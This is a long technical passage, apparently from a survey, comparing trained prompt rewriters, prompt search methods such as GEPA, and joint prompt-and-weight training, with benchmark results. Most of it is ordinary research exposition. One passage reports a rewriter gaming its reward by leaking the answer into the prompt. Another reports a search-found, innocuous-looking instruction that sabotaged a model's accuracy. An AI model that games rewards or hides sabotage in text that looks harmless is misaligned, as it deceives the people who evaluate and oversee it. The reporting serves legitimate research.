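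Reinforcement learning helped most on unfamiliar inputs. On image captions unlike the prompts used for imitation, the reward gain over the original wording rose from 0.28 after imitation to 0.48 after PPO. On user prompts it rose only from 0.29 to 0.36. Human annotators also generally preferred the images from Promptist's prompts to those from the original ones. *Learning to Rewrite Prompts for Personalized Text Generation* (2023) gives one reason imitation can fall short. Its supervised rewriter almost always copied, reordered or deleted parts of the prompt because its training examples contained no new material, while reinforcement learning left it free to add words.

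A developer can also train the image model itself on such scores, and Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that this can raise them much more than rewriting prompts does. On GenEval, an automated test of whether an image combines the requested elements correctly, the untuned Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.58, or 0.63 when a general-purpose language model rephrased the prompts. FlowGRPO, an image model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.92. On PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, rephrasing raised Stable Diffusion 3 only from 22.30 to 22.34, while a model tuned with another method reached 23.63. The rephrasing model had no reward training, so these figures understate what a rewriter can do. But Wang and colleagues also cite a trained rewriter that raised a different image model's GenEval score only from 0.66 to 0.76.

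However, FlowGRPO's GenEval score dropped from 0.92 to 0.81 when the language model rephrased the prompts. Wang and colleagues conclude that weight training had made the models dependent on the wording of their training prompts.

*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for language models. It used PPO to train Google's PaLM 2-S to rewrite the instruction for a whole task, so every question in the task shared one new instruction. The rewards were verifiable scores, such as accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 52.0%, and to 53.6% when the researchers sampled ten rewrites and kept the best. On a sentiment task where the original instruction already scored 96.3%, accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

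Some of the starting instructions were very poor. The one for GSM8K was little more than the word "SOLUTION", which the rewriter turned into "Solve the problem by following the steps in the SOLUTION." With the larger PaLM 2-L as the answering model, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 83.8%, but Promptbreeder, which searches for prompts without training a model, had already reached 83.9%. Training a rewriter therefore had no clear advantage over search for finding a single shared instruction. The case for a rewriter is stronger when different requests need different changes.

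### Black-Box Prompt Optimization

Black-Box Prompt Optimization (BPO) rewrites each request separately and learns to do this from the same kind of preference data as RLHF. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) took about 14,000 examples from four public datasets. Each example had an instruction, a preferred answer and a rejected one. Some of the preferences came from people and some from GPT-4.

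They asked ChatGPT to compare the two answers in each example and revise the instruction so that it would lead to answers more like the preferred one. If annotators had preferred the lamp demonstration to the textbook paragraph, for instance, the revised instruction might ask for an activity the child can try at home. The revision also had to keep all the information in the original and avoid adding overly detailed constraints. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to produce the revised instruction from the original alone, so in use it needs only the user's request.

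BPO learns from preferences without a separate reward model, as DPO does, and without the policy gradient derived above. This makes training simple and stable, but it also removes a check on whether the revised instructions work better. The researchers filtered out revisions in the wrong format, but their procedure did not test whether each remaining revision produced a better answer.

BPO's developers tested it on 732 prompts from four collections, with GPT-4 choosing between the answers to the original and rewritten versions. With ChatGPT as the answering model, BPO won 54% of comparisons and lost 32%, averaged over the collections. The paper reports this difference of 22.0 points as the increase in win rate. For GPT-4 as the answering model, the increase was 10.1 points. With Claude as the judge, the increases were similar, at 19.3 and 9.2 points. The 10.1-point average for GPT-4 depends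 heavily on one collection, where the increase was 28 points, compared with 2 to 6.3 points on the other three.

The preference data seem to account for most of the benefit. When ChatGPT rewrote the instructions without having learned from preferred and rejected answers, its answers improved by only 4.6 points.

Cheng and colleagues also compared BPO with weight training on two sizes of Vicuna, an open chat model. The PPO version used a learned reward model. The figures below are win rate minus loss rate, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4.

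| Comparison | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against the original model | +7.0 | +8.7 |
| DPO against the original model | +20.4 | +18.1 |
| BPO against the original model | +18.5 | +13.1 |
| BPO against PPO | +13.8 | +7.9 |
| BPO against DPO | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| BPO and PPO together against PPO | +14.8 | +12.3 |
| BPO and DPO together against DPO | +12.8 | +11.2 |
| BPO and PPO together against the original | +15.2 | +17.0 |
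| BPO and DPO together against the original | +29.1 | +32.9 |

BPO clearly beat this PPO model but only drew with DPO. BPO's small leads over DPO come from weighting the four collections equally, although their sizes differ. If every prompt counts equally, DPO leads by about 2.5 points on the smaller model and 1 point on the larger.

The comparison with PPO is also weaker evidence than it looks. PPO did much worse here than DPO, and the researchers ran it for only one pass through the data with a standard toolkit, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. BPO also had an advantage over the other methods because it learned from examples written by ChatGPT, a much stronger model than Vicuna. The judges were language models, so users might not have preferred BPO's answers by the same margin.

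The results from combining BPO with weight training are more persuasive. Adding BPO to a model already trained with PPO or DPO improved it by 11 to 15 points in every case, so rewriting prompts provided a benefit that weight training had not. Adding PPO or DPO to BPO helped less consistently. On the 7-billion-parameter model, BPO with PPO gained less over the original than BPO alone did.

### One rewriter for many models

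Cheng and colleagues used the same BPO rewriter with every model they tested, including Claude 2 and Google's text-bison, and it improved the responses of all of them. They attribute this to training data that contained answers from many models. With the rewriter, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 beat the unaided 70-billion-parameter version by 11.9 points. A developer who fine-tunes weights instead needs access to them and has to start again with each new model.

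BPO's rewriter never learned from the results of its own rewrites. The rewriters in most successors from 2025 and 2026 do, usually through GRPO. In *PromptEnhancer*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2025) first trained a 7-billion-parameter rewriter on about 485,000 examples, then optimised it with a learned reward model that scores each image against the user's original prompt on 24 criteria, such as counting and negation. The frozen image model's average accuracy rose by 5.1 points. Accuracy on counting rose by 15 points, but accuracy fell slightly in two categories, including text layout.

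Later prompt rewriters for image generation split the reward into parts. *PRISM* (2026) scores aesthetics, preference and faithfulness to the request separately. *APE* (2026) normalises each score within the group before adding them up, which prevents a score with a wide range from dominating the total.

Much of the newer work on language models uses verifiable rewards. In *GPS*, Batorski and Swoboda (2025) trained a rewriter on mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions, then used it on tasks outside its training. They also trained a version that wrote one prompt per task, which allows a direct comparison with rewriting each request separately. Separate prompts gave better results on summarising dialogues (40.0 against 36.9 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries) and on simplifying sentences. The shared prompt was more accurate at deciding whether a sentence was subjective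 or objective (70.4% against 65.1%). Batorski and Swoboda suggest that one well-tuned prompt can be enough when a task calls for the same simple distinction every time.

A model that rewrites each request can also cheat by solving the question and putting the answer in the prompt. The frozen model then only has to copy the answer, so replacing it with a stronger one brings little benefit. Batorski and Swoboda tried subtracting a point from the reward when an LLM judge found that the prompt gave away the answer. They also tried testing some of the prompts on different questions from the same task, where a leaked answer is useless. Both remedies helped larger answering models make better use of the prompts. Rewriters of search queries have the opposite problem, according to *SAGE* (2025). Modern search engines do so well on the original query that a rewriter can earn a high reward by copying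 it, and training then stops exploring alternatives.

*How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves each request unchanged and trains a small model to add advice to it. An advisor trained with the inexpensive GPT-4.1 mini raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test set had only 25 cases. The gain shrinks when the answering model already has the information that the advice supplies. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, the advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from about 33 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. On a standard set of mathematics problems, advice made no significant difference.

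The method did especially well when users had different unstated preferences. Asawa and colleagues invented users who each wanted reviews of a certain length. The trained advisor earned an average reward of 0.94, on a rule-based scale where an exact match earned the maximum of 1. It even beat a fixed prompt that listed every user's preference, apparently because the answering model did not always find and apply the right one.

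The same researchers also trained an answering model's weights directly for comparison. On Kalamang, an open model with 7 billion parameters scored 31.2 unaided, 39.0 with a trained 3-billion-parameter advisor and 42.4 after reinforcement learning on its own weights. The gain from the advisor was about 70% of the gain from weight training, which fits the researchers' view that direct training is better when the weights are available. Align-Pro analyses the same gap mathematically.

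### Delay and altered intent

A rewriter adds delay because it must finish its prompt before the main model can start to answer. Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026), in *RLPE*, object that this overhead applies to every query. They instead train a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten of the answering model's attempts, marked right or wrong, and write one prompt for the whole task. The trained model is then no longer needed, which removes the delay, but the prompt is no longer tailored to each request. With accuracy as the reward, the trained model's prompts reached 51.6% on a set of puzzles, against 44.8% for prompts by GPT-5.6 Sol, a far larger model. On a planning benchmark it scored 46.6%, behind both Claude Opus 5 and the search method GEPA. Its prompts also improved answering models six times larger than the one used in training.

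*Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) keeps the separate treatment by training an image model's text encoder to respond to the original prompt as it would to the rewritten one. In related earlier work on language models, Cheng and colleagues used BPO's prompts to generate better training answers, and Llama models trained on these answers beat models trained on the original data. Both approaches need access to the model's weights, which many users of rewriters lack.

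For long tasks, good advice can save more time than it takes to produce. Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor model to help coding agents fix bugs efficiently, rewarding both success and speed. The advisor reduced the average number of steps Gemini 3 Pro took from 31.7 to 26.3 without lowering its success rate. This kind of saving isn't possible when a chatbot answers in one short reply.

Changes to the user's intent are harder to deal with, because the user may not notice them. Cheng and colleagues found that BPO sometimes narrowed a general request, contradicted the original or ignored the accompanying context. When a user asked for a summary, BPO tended to edit the passage as well as the instruction. They also applied BPO five times in a row to a question about what would have happened if Alan Turing had not cracked the Enigma code. By the fifth round, BPO had added a request for a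 detailed analysis of casualties and the Holocaust, neither of which the user had mentioned.

Defenders reply that people can at least read a rewritten prompt. Cheng and colleagues found these errors by comparing the original and rewritten prompts. A product could show users the rewrite and let them reject it, though this would add to the delay. Adding advice, as Asawa and colleagues do, guarantees that the user's own words reach the answering model, but the advice can be bad. Without advice, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax problems was 64.8%. Advice from their advisor lowered it to 52.0% before the advisor was trained and raised it to 76.8% afterward.

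## The case for searching for one better prompt

Prompt search produces one prompt for all requests, so a developer can read and test it before any user depends on it. Nobody can check all of a rewriter's output in advance, because it produces new text for every request. Prompt search also trains no weights. It uses an existing language model to write candidate prompts and a reward to choose which ones to keep.

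The aim is to find the prompt that gives the frozen model the highest expected reward. A developer who can only send text to the model cannot calculate which change of wording would raise that reward, so has to try different prompts.

### Propose, run, score, keep

The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic search loop. The developer starts with a few prompts, runs the frozen model with each one on a set of examples, and scores the answers. The developer then discards the lowest-scoring prompts, has a language model write new ones based on the rest, and repeats. When the search stops, the developer keeps the best prompt found.

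In this simple version, the model that writes new prompts is mostly guessing, because it has no information about what was wrong with the old ones. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an early method, OPRO, that gives the model a list of earlier prompts with their scores so that it can look for a pattern. Newer methods use reflection, in which the model also reads the failed attempts.

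### How GEPA works

The best example of reflection is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, whose developers reported a higher average score than GRPO's. As Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe it, the developer first splits the training examples into a feedback set, which the reflecting model may read, and a selection set, which only supplies scores. GEPA scores the starting prompt on every selection example and then repeats these steps:

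1. Choose a prompt from the pool of candidates.
2. Run the frozen model with that prompt on a small batch of feedback examples.
3. Collect the model's reasoning, its answers, their scores and any text that the scoring process produced, such as a compiler error or a list of the instructions an answer broke.
4. Give all of this to a language model, which works out how the prompt contributed to the failures and writes a revised version.
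5. Run the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it unless the average score rises.
6. Score a successful revision on every selection example and add it to the pool.

When GEPA has used its allotted rollouts, it returns the prompt with the highest average score on the selection set. If a system uses several prompts, such as one for searching and another for answering, GEPA revises them in turn. The test in step 5 saves computation because GEPA uses only a few rollouts on a bad revision.

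One of the tasks was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The system searches once, summarises what it found and then searches again. The starting prompt for the second search was a single line that named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 mini includes instructions to look for what the first search missed and not just paraphrase the question. It also includes an example: if the first document has the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the second search should be for the region. With GEPA's prompts, the system's score rose from 38% to 69%.

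Prompts optimised with one model can also help another. The prompts GEPA found using Qwen3 8B, a small open model, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score over six tasks by 9 points, compared with 12 points for prompts optimised directly for GPT-4.1 mini.

Reading a prompt is not enough to predict its effect, however. Agrawal and colleagues also used their search to find an instruction that would lower accuracy without contradicting the task. The search added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to an ordinary instruction about answer format. GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 76% to 10%, mainly because the model ended most responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. A reviewer could easily have thought this prompt odd but harmless.

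### Which prompts survive

Step 1 needs a rule for choosing which prompt to revise. Suppose a developer wants one instruction for a chatbot that helps parents, and has scored three candidates from 0 to 1 on three requests.

| Instruction | Phases of the moon | Why ice floats | School admission form | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: suggest a demonstration with household objects | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
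| B: compare the topic to a household object | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| C: give numbered steps | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.47 |

GEPA first selects the prompts that score best on at least one example. A and B tie for best on the moon, A leads on ice and C leads on the form. GEPA then drops B, because A does at least as well on every request and better on one. C stays, despite having the lowest average score. GEPA randomly picks which remaining prompt to revise, with each prompt's chance proportional to the number of examples it leads, so it picks A two-thirds of the time and C one-third.

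A greedy search would always revise A. A beam search keeps the few prompts with the highest averages. If it kept two, they would be A and B, which contain nearly the same idea, and it would discard the only prompt that works for forms.

GEPA's rule suits learned reward models in one way, because it compares scores only within a request and the arbitrary constants in those scores cancel. But a reward model's scores are finely graded, so a lead of 0.01 would be enough to keep a prompt as a candidate, even if that lead was well within the model's error.

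To test the rule, Agrawal and colleagues replaced it with the alternatives and left the rest of GEPA unchanged. They used Qwen3 8B on HotpotQA, fact-checking, instruction-following and a task that involves hiding private information from an outside model. They scored the results with each task's own metric rather than a learned reward model. The starting prompts averaged 48.84. GEPA's rule raised the average by 12.44 points, greedy selection by 6.05, and beam search with four prompts by 5.11. On instruction-following, greedy selection ended about 6.5 points below the starting prompt.

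Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, question whether a search needs a pool of prompts. In their method, ReAPO, a language model agent repeatedly revises a single prompt. Each round, it runs the current prompt on the whole training set, examines up to 15 of the worst attempts, and decides what to change or whether to return to an earlier version. With GPT-4.1 mini as both the optimiser and the answering model, ReAPO did about as well as GEPA or better on five of six public benchmarks, averaged over five runs. The researchers also warn that random variation on small benchmarks can change the apparent ranking of search methods.

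One of the ReAPO paper's own tests, in which a system looked up insurance claims and recommended whether to appeal, shows how keeping a pool of prompts can help. An early ReAPO revision made the system return its answer as plain text, although only answers submitted through a particular tool counted. The mistake remained in every later revision. ReAPO finished at 80.2% and GEPA, which keeps a pool, at 90.3%, though ReAPO scored higher on three other business tasks. A greedy search may be good enough if the optimiser analyses failures carefully, but it has no alternative prompts to return to when a bad change goes unnoticed.

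### Searching with a person's preferences

GEPA needs a score for every attempt. People are unreliable at giving numerical scores, but they can usually pick the better of two answers. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) introduces APOHF, a search method that needs only these choices.

A language model first writes a fixed list of candidate prompts from a rough initial prompt or a few examples of the task. In each round, APOHF picks two of them and shows the user an answer from each. It models the user's choice with the Bradley-Terry formula, except that the score, $u$, applies to a prompt instead of an answer. A small neural network estimates $u$ from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt's meaning. The network is in effect a reward model for prompts, and it can use the results of similar prompts to estimate the quality of one the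 user has never tried.

The remaining problem is which pair to show. Always comparing the two apparent favourites would reveal little about the rest of the list, while random pairs would waste the user's time on poor prompts. Statisticians call this a duelling bandit problem: a learner must find the best option when it only observes which of two options won. APOHF takes the prompt with the highest estimate as $p_1$ and then chooses

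$$p_2=\arg\max_p\;\big[h(p)+\nu\,s(p,p_1)\big],$$

where $h(p)$ is the network's estimate, $s(p,p_1)$ measures the uncertainty about how $p$ compares with $p_1$, and $\nu$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. With $\nu=1$, a prompt with an estimate of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4 would be chosen over one with an estimate of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The user's answer is more informative about the less familiar prompt.

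Lin and colleagues tested APOHF on 30 tasks that involved finding an instruction to fit a set of inputs and outputs. It found better instructions than random search and two other bandit methods. The researchers simulated the user's choices by drawing them at random from the formula, with each prompt's accuracy as its true $u$. With accuracy measured from 0 to 1, a prompt that is right 90% of the time beats one that is right 60% of the time in only 57% of comparisons. The simulated user was therefore very inconsistent, but had none of the systematic biases of real users, such as a liking for long answers.

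### Prompted base models against tuned ones

DRPO replaces the person with an LLM judge and aims at the general helpfulness that developers usually get from RLHF. In *Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo chose the criteria that mattered for each request. For a question about today's news, one criterion might be whether the answer states the limits of the model's knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo scored the answer on each criterion, averaged the scores and wrote feedback, which it used to revise the prompt. A beam search kept the best versions of the prompt.

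DRPO optimises a general instruction and a set of example answers. For each request, the frozen model receives the same instruction and the two examples most similar to that request, so a small part of the prompt varies.

The researchers applied DRPO to base models, which have only been pretrained, and to versions tuned with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF or both. Another version of GPT-4 Turbo rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The table gives the average ratings.

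| Model | Base, basic prompt | Base, DRPO | Tuned, basic prompt | Tuned, DRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.10 | 4.06 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.02 | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.83 | 3.88 | 4.07 | 4.40 |

The base model with DRPO's prompt beat the tuned model with a basic prompt for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, but not for Llama 3 8B. This comparison puts the tuned models at a disadvantage, because a developer can optimise their prompts too. When both versions used DRPO's prompts, the tuned version beat the base version for both Llama models and matched it for Mistral.

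The example answers contributed much more than the instruction. Replacing the optimised instruction with a basic one lowered the Llama 2 base model's rating from 4.23 to 4.17, while removing the examples instead lowered it to 3.63. GPT-4 Turbo had written most of the examples and refined them, so the base models may have been imitating a stronger model's style, and a judge from the same family might also favour that style. The choice of search method mattered far less than in GEPA's tests. On the tuned Mistral model, beam search reached 4.06 and greedy search reached 4.02.

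### Choosing the prompt and the number of samples together

The prompt that gives the best single answer may not be the best one to use if the system will generate several. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with majority voting, in which the system samples several answers and returns the most common. One prompt leads to the correct answer 40% of the time on one question and 90% of the time on another. A second prompt is right 62% of the time on both. The first is better for single answers, averaging 65% against 62%. With ten votes, the first falls to about 63% and the second rises to about 77%, because voting raises accuracy on questions a prompt usually gets right and lowers it on those it usually gets wrong. The first prompt's accuracy drops from 40% to about 27% on one question and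 has little room to rise from 90% on the other.

Best-of-n can also reverse a ranking, for a different reason. Suppose one prompt always produces an answer to the moon question that scores 0.8. Another produces the lamp answer (1.2) 40% of the time and the textbook answer (0.2) otherwise, for an average of 0.6. An ordinary prompt search would reject the second prompt because its average is lower. But if the system samples four answers and returns the best, the second prompt averages about 1.07, while the first still scores 0.8.

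Mahmud and colleagues propose inference-aware prompt optimisation, or IAPO, which treats every combination of a prompt and a number of samples as a separate option. Their algorithm divides its budget over several rounds and drops the worse half of the options after each. A batch of 32 answers can also be used as two batches of 16 or four of 8, so testing the larger numbers provides data on the smaller ones without further sampling. Users can weight qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness against each other and against the compute used for sampling, and the algorithm finds the best option for each weighting.

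IAPO is unusually relevant to a comparison with RLHF because its best-of-n tests on chat and summarisation used publicly available learned reward models. Its voting tests used exact matches with known answers. Across all the tests, choosing the prompt and the number of samples together did up to 25% better than choosing them separately, and up to 50% better than optimising only the prompt. These percentages measure reward minus a penalty for sampling, so they do not show how much users would prefer the answers. IAPO also chooses from a ready-made list of 20 to 48 prompts rather than writing new ones.

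### Does the search need more than a number?

*GEPA* argues that a language model can learn more from text, such as a compiler's error message, than from a score. *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) points out that a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, whereas a written reason can indicate which way to change the prompt. It shows that, under idealised assumptions, a search guided by such directions improves at a rate that does not depend on how many things there are to change, while a search using only scores slows down exponentially as that number grows. The paper presents this result as motivation, not as a guarantee for real prompts.

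If they are right, learned reward models are at a disadvantage in prompt search, because they usually return only a number. Dumitrescu and colleagues tested this by restricting the information given to ReAPO's optimiser. The full version gave it the inputs, the attempts, the scores and the evaluator's feedback. A restricted version gave it a score for each example and feedback on the failures, but not the inputs or the attempts. The score-only version gave it just the average score after each round. The answering model was always GPT-4.1 mini, and the figures are percentages.

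| Task | Optimiser | Full | Scores and feedback | Average score only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 68.5 | 36.1 | 39.3 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 68.2 | 66.6 | 66.8 |
| Fact-checking | GPT-4.1 mini | 54.3 | 52.6 | 51.9 |
| Fact-checking | GPT-5 | 59.1 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.8 | 51.1 | 50.6 |
| Instruction-following | GPT-5 | 52.0 | 53.3 | 51.0 |
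| Mathematics | GPT-4.1 mini | 61.6 | 59.1 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics | GPT-5 | 61.8 | 59.5 | 59.8 |

The large loss on HotpotQA occurred only with the weaker optimiser, which found nothing better than the starting prompt when it had only the average score. GPT-5 did nearly as well with only the average score as with the details. Dumitrescu and colleagues suspect that it had prior knowledge of what good prompts for well-known public benchmarks look like. The results on their business tasks fit this explanation. On common tasks such as database queries and product questions, limiting GPT-5 to the average score lowered the result by less than one point. On scheduling meetings under a company's particular rules, the result fell from 71.1% to 36.1%, below the starting prompt's 51.4%.

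The middle column shows that feedback without the attempts themselves was no more useful overall than a single average. Two studies found similar results for harnesses, the code that surrounds a model and controls what information it gets. In *Meta-Harness* (2026), the median accuracy on text classification was 34.6% when the optimiser was given only scores, 34.9% when it was also given written summaries, and 50.0% when it could read full records of the attempts. In *MoMHa* (2026), the best accuracy was 41.0% with scores, 34.9% with summaries added, and 57.0% with full records. *MoMHa* suggests that the summaries hid which step had caused a failure.

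A developer who uses a learned reward model can still show the optimiser every request and answer with its score, but not the evaluator's reasons. ReAPO's score-only condition removed the answers as well, so it probably overstates how much a search would lose by using a reward model.

The value of the evaluator's extra information seems to depend on the task. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) optimised a prompt for analysing facility-support requests. When the evaluator gave a separate score for each aspect of the answer, the search reached a validation score of 0.80 within 100 rollouts. With only the total, it needed about 600. The final test scores were 86.3 with separate scores and 82.5 with only the total. This extra information was numerical, so a reward model with several outputs could also supply it. In the same paper's experiments on code for graphics chips,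 the evaluator returned compiler errors and failed tests. Without them, the share of programs that ran at least 10% faster than the standard version fell from 32.3% to 12.9%.

Lee and colleagues found an even clearer effect when they searched for drug-like molecules, scored by computer on how well they bind to a protein and how suitable they are as drugs. The average score was 9.91 with preferences and written feedback, but 8.17 with preferences alone, barely above the 8.13 from sampling many molecules without any feedback. With feedback that belonged to other molecules, it was 7.81. The real feedback included chemical measurements and comparisons with known compounds, facts that the language model could not have worked out from the molecule's formula. An ordinary chat answer contains fewer such hidden facts.

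For prompts, there is also evidence that the content of the feedback matters less than its supporters assume. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet revise prompts after comparing its answers with reference answers that they had deliberately made wrong. This did not significantly reduce accuracy on science questions, logic puzzles or arithmetic, although leaving out the reference answers did reduce it on the logic puzzles. The researchers think most of the improvement came from general instructions, such as to reason step by step or to avoid answering "unknown", which a model can write without learning anything from a particular question. Their main tests had a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could have missed smaller ones. When they also checked each new prompt on a validation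 set, as GEPA does, the chance of detecting a large effect was only 12%.

Text feedback can also be used to train a model's weights. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) found that training with written critiques generally worked better than telling the model only whether its previous answer was correct. So when a prompt search that uses error messages beats a training run that uses only scores, some of the difference may come from the information in the error messages rather than from optimising prompts instead of weights.

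None of these experiments removed text from a search that used a reward model trained on human preferences, so the size of the loss in that case is unknown. A numerical score is clearly enough for deciding which prompts to keep. *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and uses a learned reward model to predict how much each candidate prompt will help, without running the answering model during the search. To help the optimiser propose new prompts, a developer could show it written assessments from a generative reward model. The developer could also show a language model a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same request and ask it what made the difference, much as BPO's developers did with preferred and rejected answers. Its explanation would be a guess about why the reward model scored the answers differently, but the search can test the guess by scoring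 the prompt that results.

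## The case for updating prompts and weights together

A developer who can train a model's weights can also search for a better prompt in the same project. Supporters of doing both argue that the two methods learn different things. A prompt can hold rules that someone could write down, such as the format of an answer or a common mistake to avoid, while weights can hold skills that are hard to put into words, such as carrying out a long calculation without errors. If so, a developer who uses only one method would miss part of what the model could learn.

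With $\theta$ for the weights and $p$ for the prompt, the joint problem is

$$\max_{\theta,\,p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid p,x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Ordinary training holds $p$ fixed, and prompt search holds $\theta$ fixed.

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, call the two kinds of knowledge declarative and procedural. They say these terms describe their intuition and the patterns they noticed, not a mechanism they measured. In their tests, how training compared with prompt evolution varied by task. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered questions with a search engine, training alone reached 44.2% and prompt evolution alone 34.0%. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached 56.3% with training and 57.3% with prompt evolution.

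### Prompt first, then weights

The simplest combination runs the two methods in turn. Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024) introduced BetterTogether in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*. It optimises the prompt, trains the weights and then optimises the prompt again. They expected the first optimised prompt to produce more correct answers to train on, and the last one to suit the fine-tuned model. Both kinds of step use the model's own attempts that passed a test. The prompt step picks a few to include in the prompt as examples, and the weight step fine-tunes the model on all of them. The reward is therefore verifiable, and the method uses no policy gradient.

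Soylu and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, school mathematics and identifying iris species from measurements. Combining prompt and weight steps did best in seven of the nine pairings of model and task, though no single order won consistently. Mistral 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA was 17.2% at the start, 22.9% after weight training alone, 33.8% after prompt optimisation alone and 37.6% after all three steps. On the iris task, however, Llama 3 8B scored 79.3% with an optimised prompt but only 44.0% when weight training followed. The researchers wrote that they did not yet understand why both steps matter.

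*ClusterFewshot* (2026) later tested a stronger model, Qwen2.5 7B, on school mathematics problems and found that training the weights before optimising the prompt had little benefit over optimising the prompt alone. The training raised accuracy from 85.6% to 87.2% with one prompt optimiser, lowered it from 84.8% to 83.1% with another, and changed it by only 0.1 points with a third.

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2026), in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*, replaced the fine-tuning step with GRPO. Their method, mmGRPO, works on systems that call a model several times with different prompts. It first optimises the prompts, then freezes them and trains the weights. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on classifying bank customers' questions, finding documents to check a claim, and using an outside model without revealing private information.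 An LLM judge scored the privacy task, and the other two had verifiable rewards. The average score was 66.3 before optimisation, 70.0 with prompt optimisation alone, 71.2 with GRPO alone and 73.4 with both.

Ziems and colleagues suggest that a good prompt helps because training depends on the quality of its early rollouts. But the gain of 2.2 points over GRPO alone is small compared with what better tuning can achieve. On the document task, Qwen3 8B scored 71.0 with GRPO and 71.5 with both methods. The researchers later changed how they grouped the rollouts, adjusted other settings and reached 75.3 without optimising the prompt.

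### Fast-Slow Training

Sequential methods leave the prompt unchanged while the model changes around it. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Fast and Slow*, instead keep updating both. They call the weights "slow" because changes to them are expensive and lasting, and treat prompts as "fast" weights that a developer can replace at any time. Their method, Fast-Slow Training (FST), repeats this loop:

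1. Fetch the questions for the next six training steps.
2. Run the prompt-search method GEPA on some of these questions with the current model, starting from the current prompts. A separate model, GPT-5.2, reads failed attempts and proposes small edits.
3. Keep four or eight prompts that do well on different questions.
4. For each question, sample eight answers, divided equally among the prompts.
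5. Score the answers, compare each with the average of all eight, and update the weights. After six such updates, return to step 1.

Step 5 compares answers from different prompts with each other. If one prompt leads to more correct answers to a question, those answers tend to get positive advantages, and training makes them more likely under that prompt.

The main experiments used verifiable rewards on three tasks: predicting the output of a program (CodeIO), competition-style mathematics, and HoVer-hard, in which the model writes a search query to find the remaining Wikipedia articles needed to check a claim. The researchers used the released Qwen3 8B for CodeIO and HoVer-hard. That model was already close to its limit on mathematics, so for that task they fine-tuned their own version from the base model.

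To compare final performance, they fitted an S-shaped curve to each run's accuracy and estimated the ceiling it was approaching.

| Task | Ceiling with reinforcement learning alone | Ceiling with FST | Reduction in steps to match the best result of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 43.0% | 47.4% | 3.0 times |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% | 1.4 times |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3% | 25.0% | 3.0 times |

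The step counts leave out the rollouts GEPA uses to test prompts. With those included, FST still needed 51% fewer rollouts on CodeIO and HoVer-hard and 16% fewer on mathematics. The ceilings are smoothed estimates, not firm limits. In another of the paper's comparisons, the best checkpoint from reinforcement learning alone scored 19.7% on HoVer-hard, above its estimated ceiling of 17.3%.

The advantage also held for a larger model. With Qwen3 32B on HoVer-hard, the fitted ceiling was 22.3% for FST and 19.9% for reinforcement learning. FST also matched reinforcement learning's best result in half the steps.

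Tiwari and colleagues then separated the contributions of prompt and weights. Test accuracy on HoVer-hard was 21.2% with the full FST system, 11.6% with the trained weights and original prompt, and 10.6% with the original weights and evolved prompt. On mathematics, nearly all the improvement came from the weights. The researchers think this was because their fine-tuned model was poor at following instructions, so it benefited less from a better prompt.

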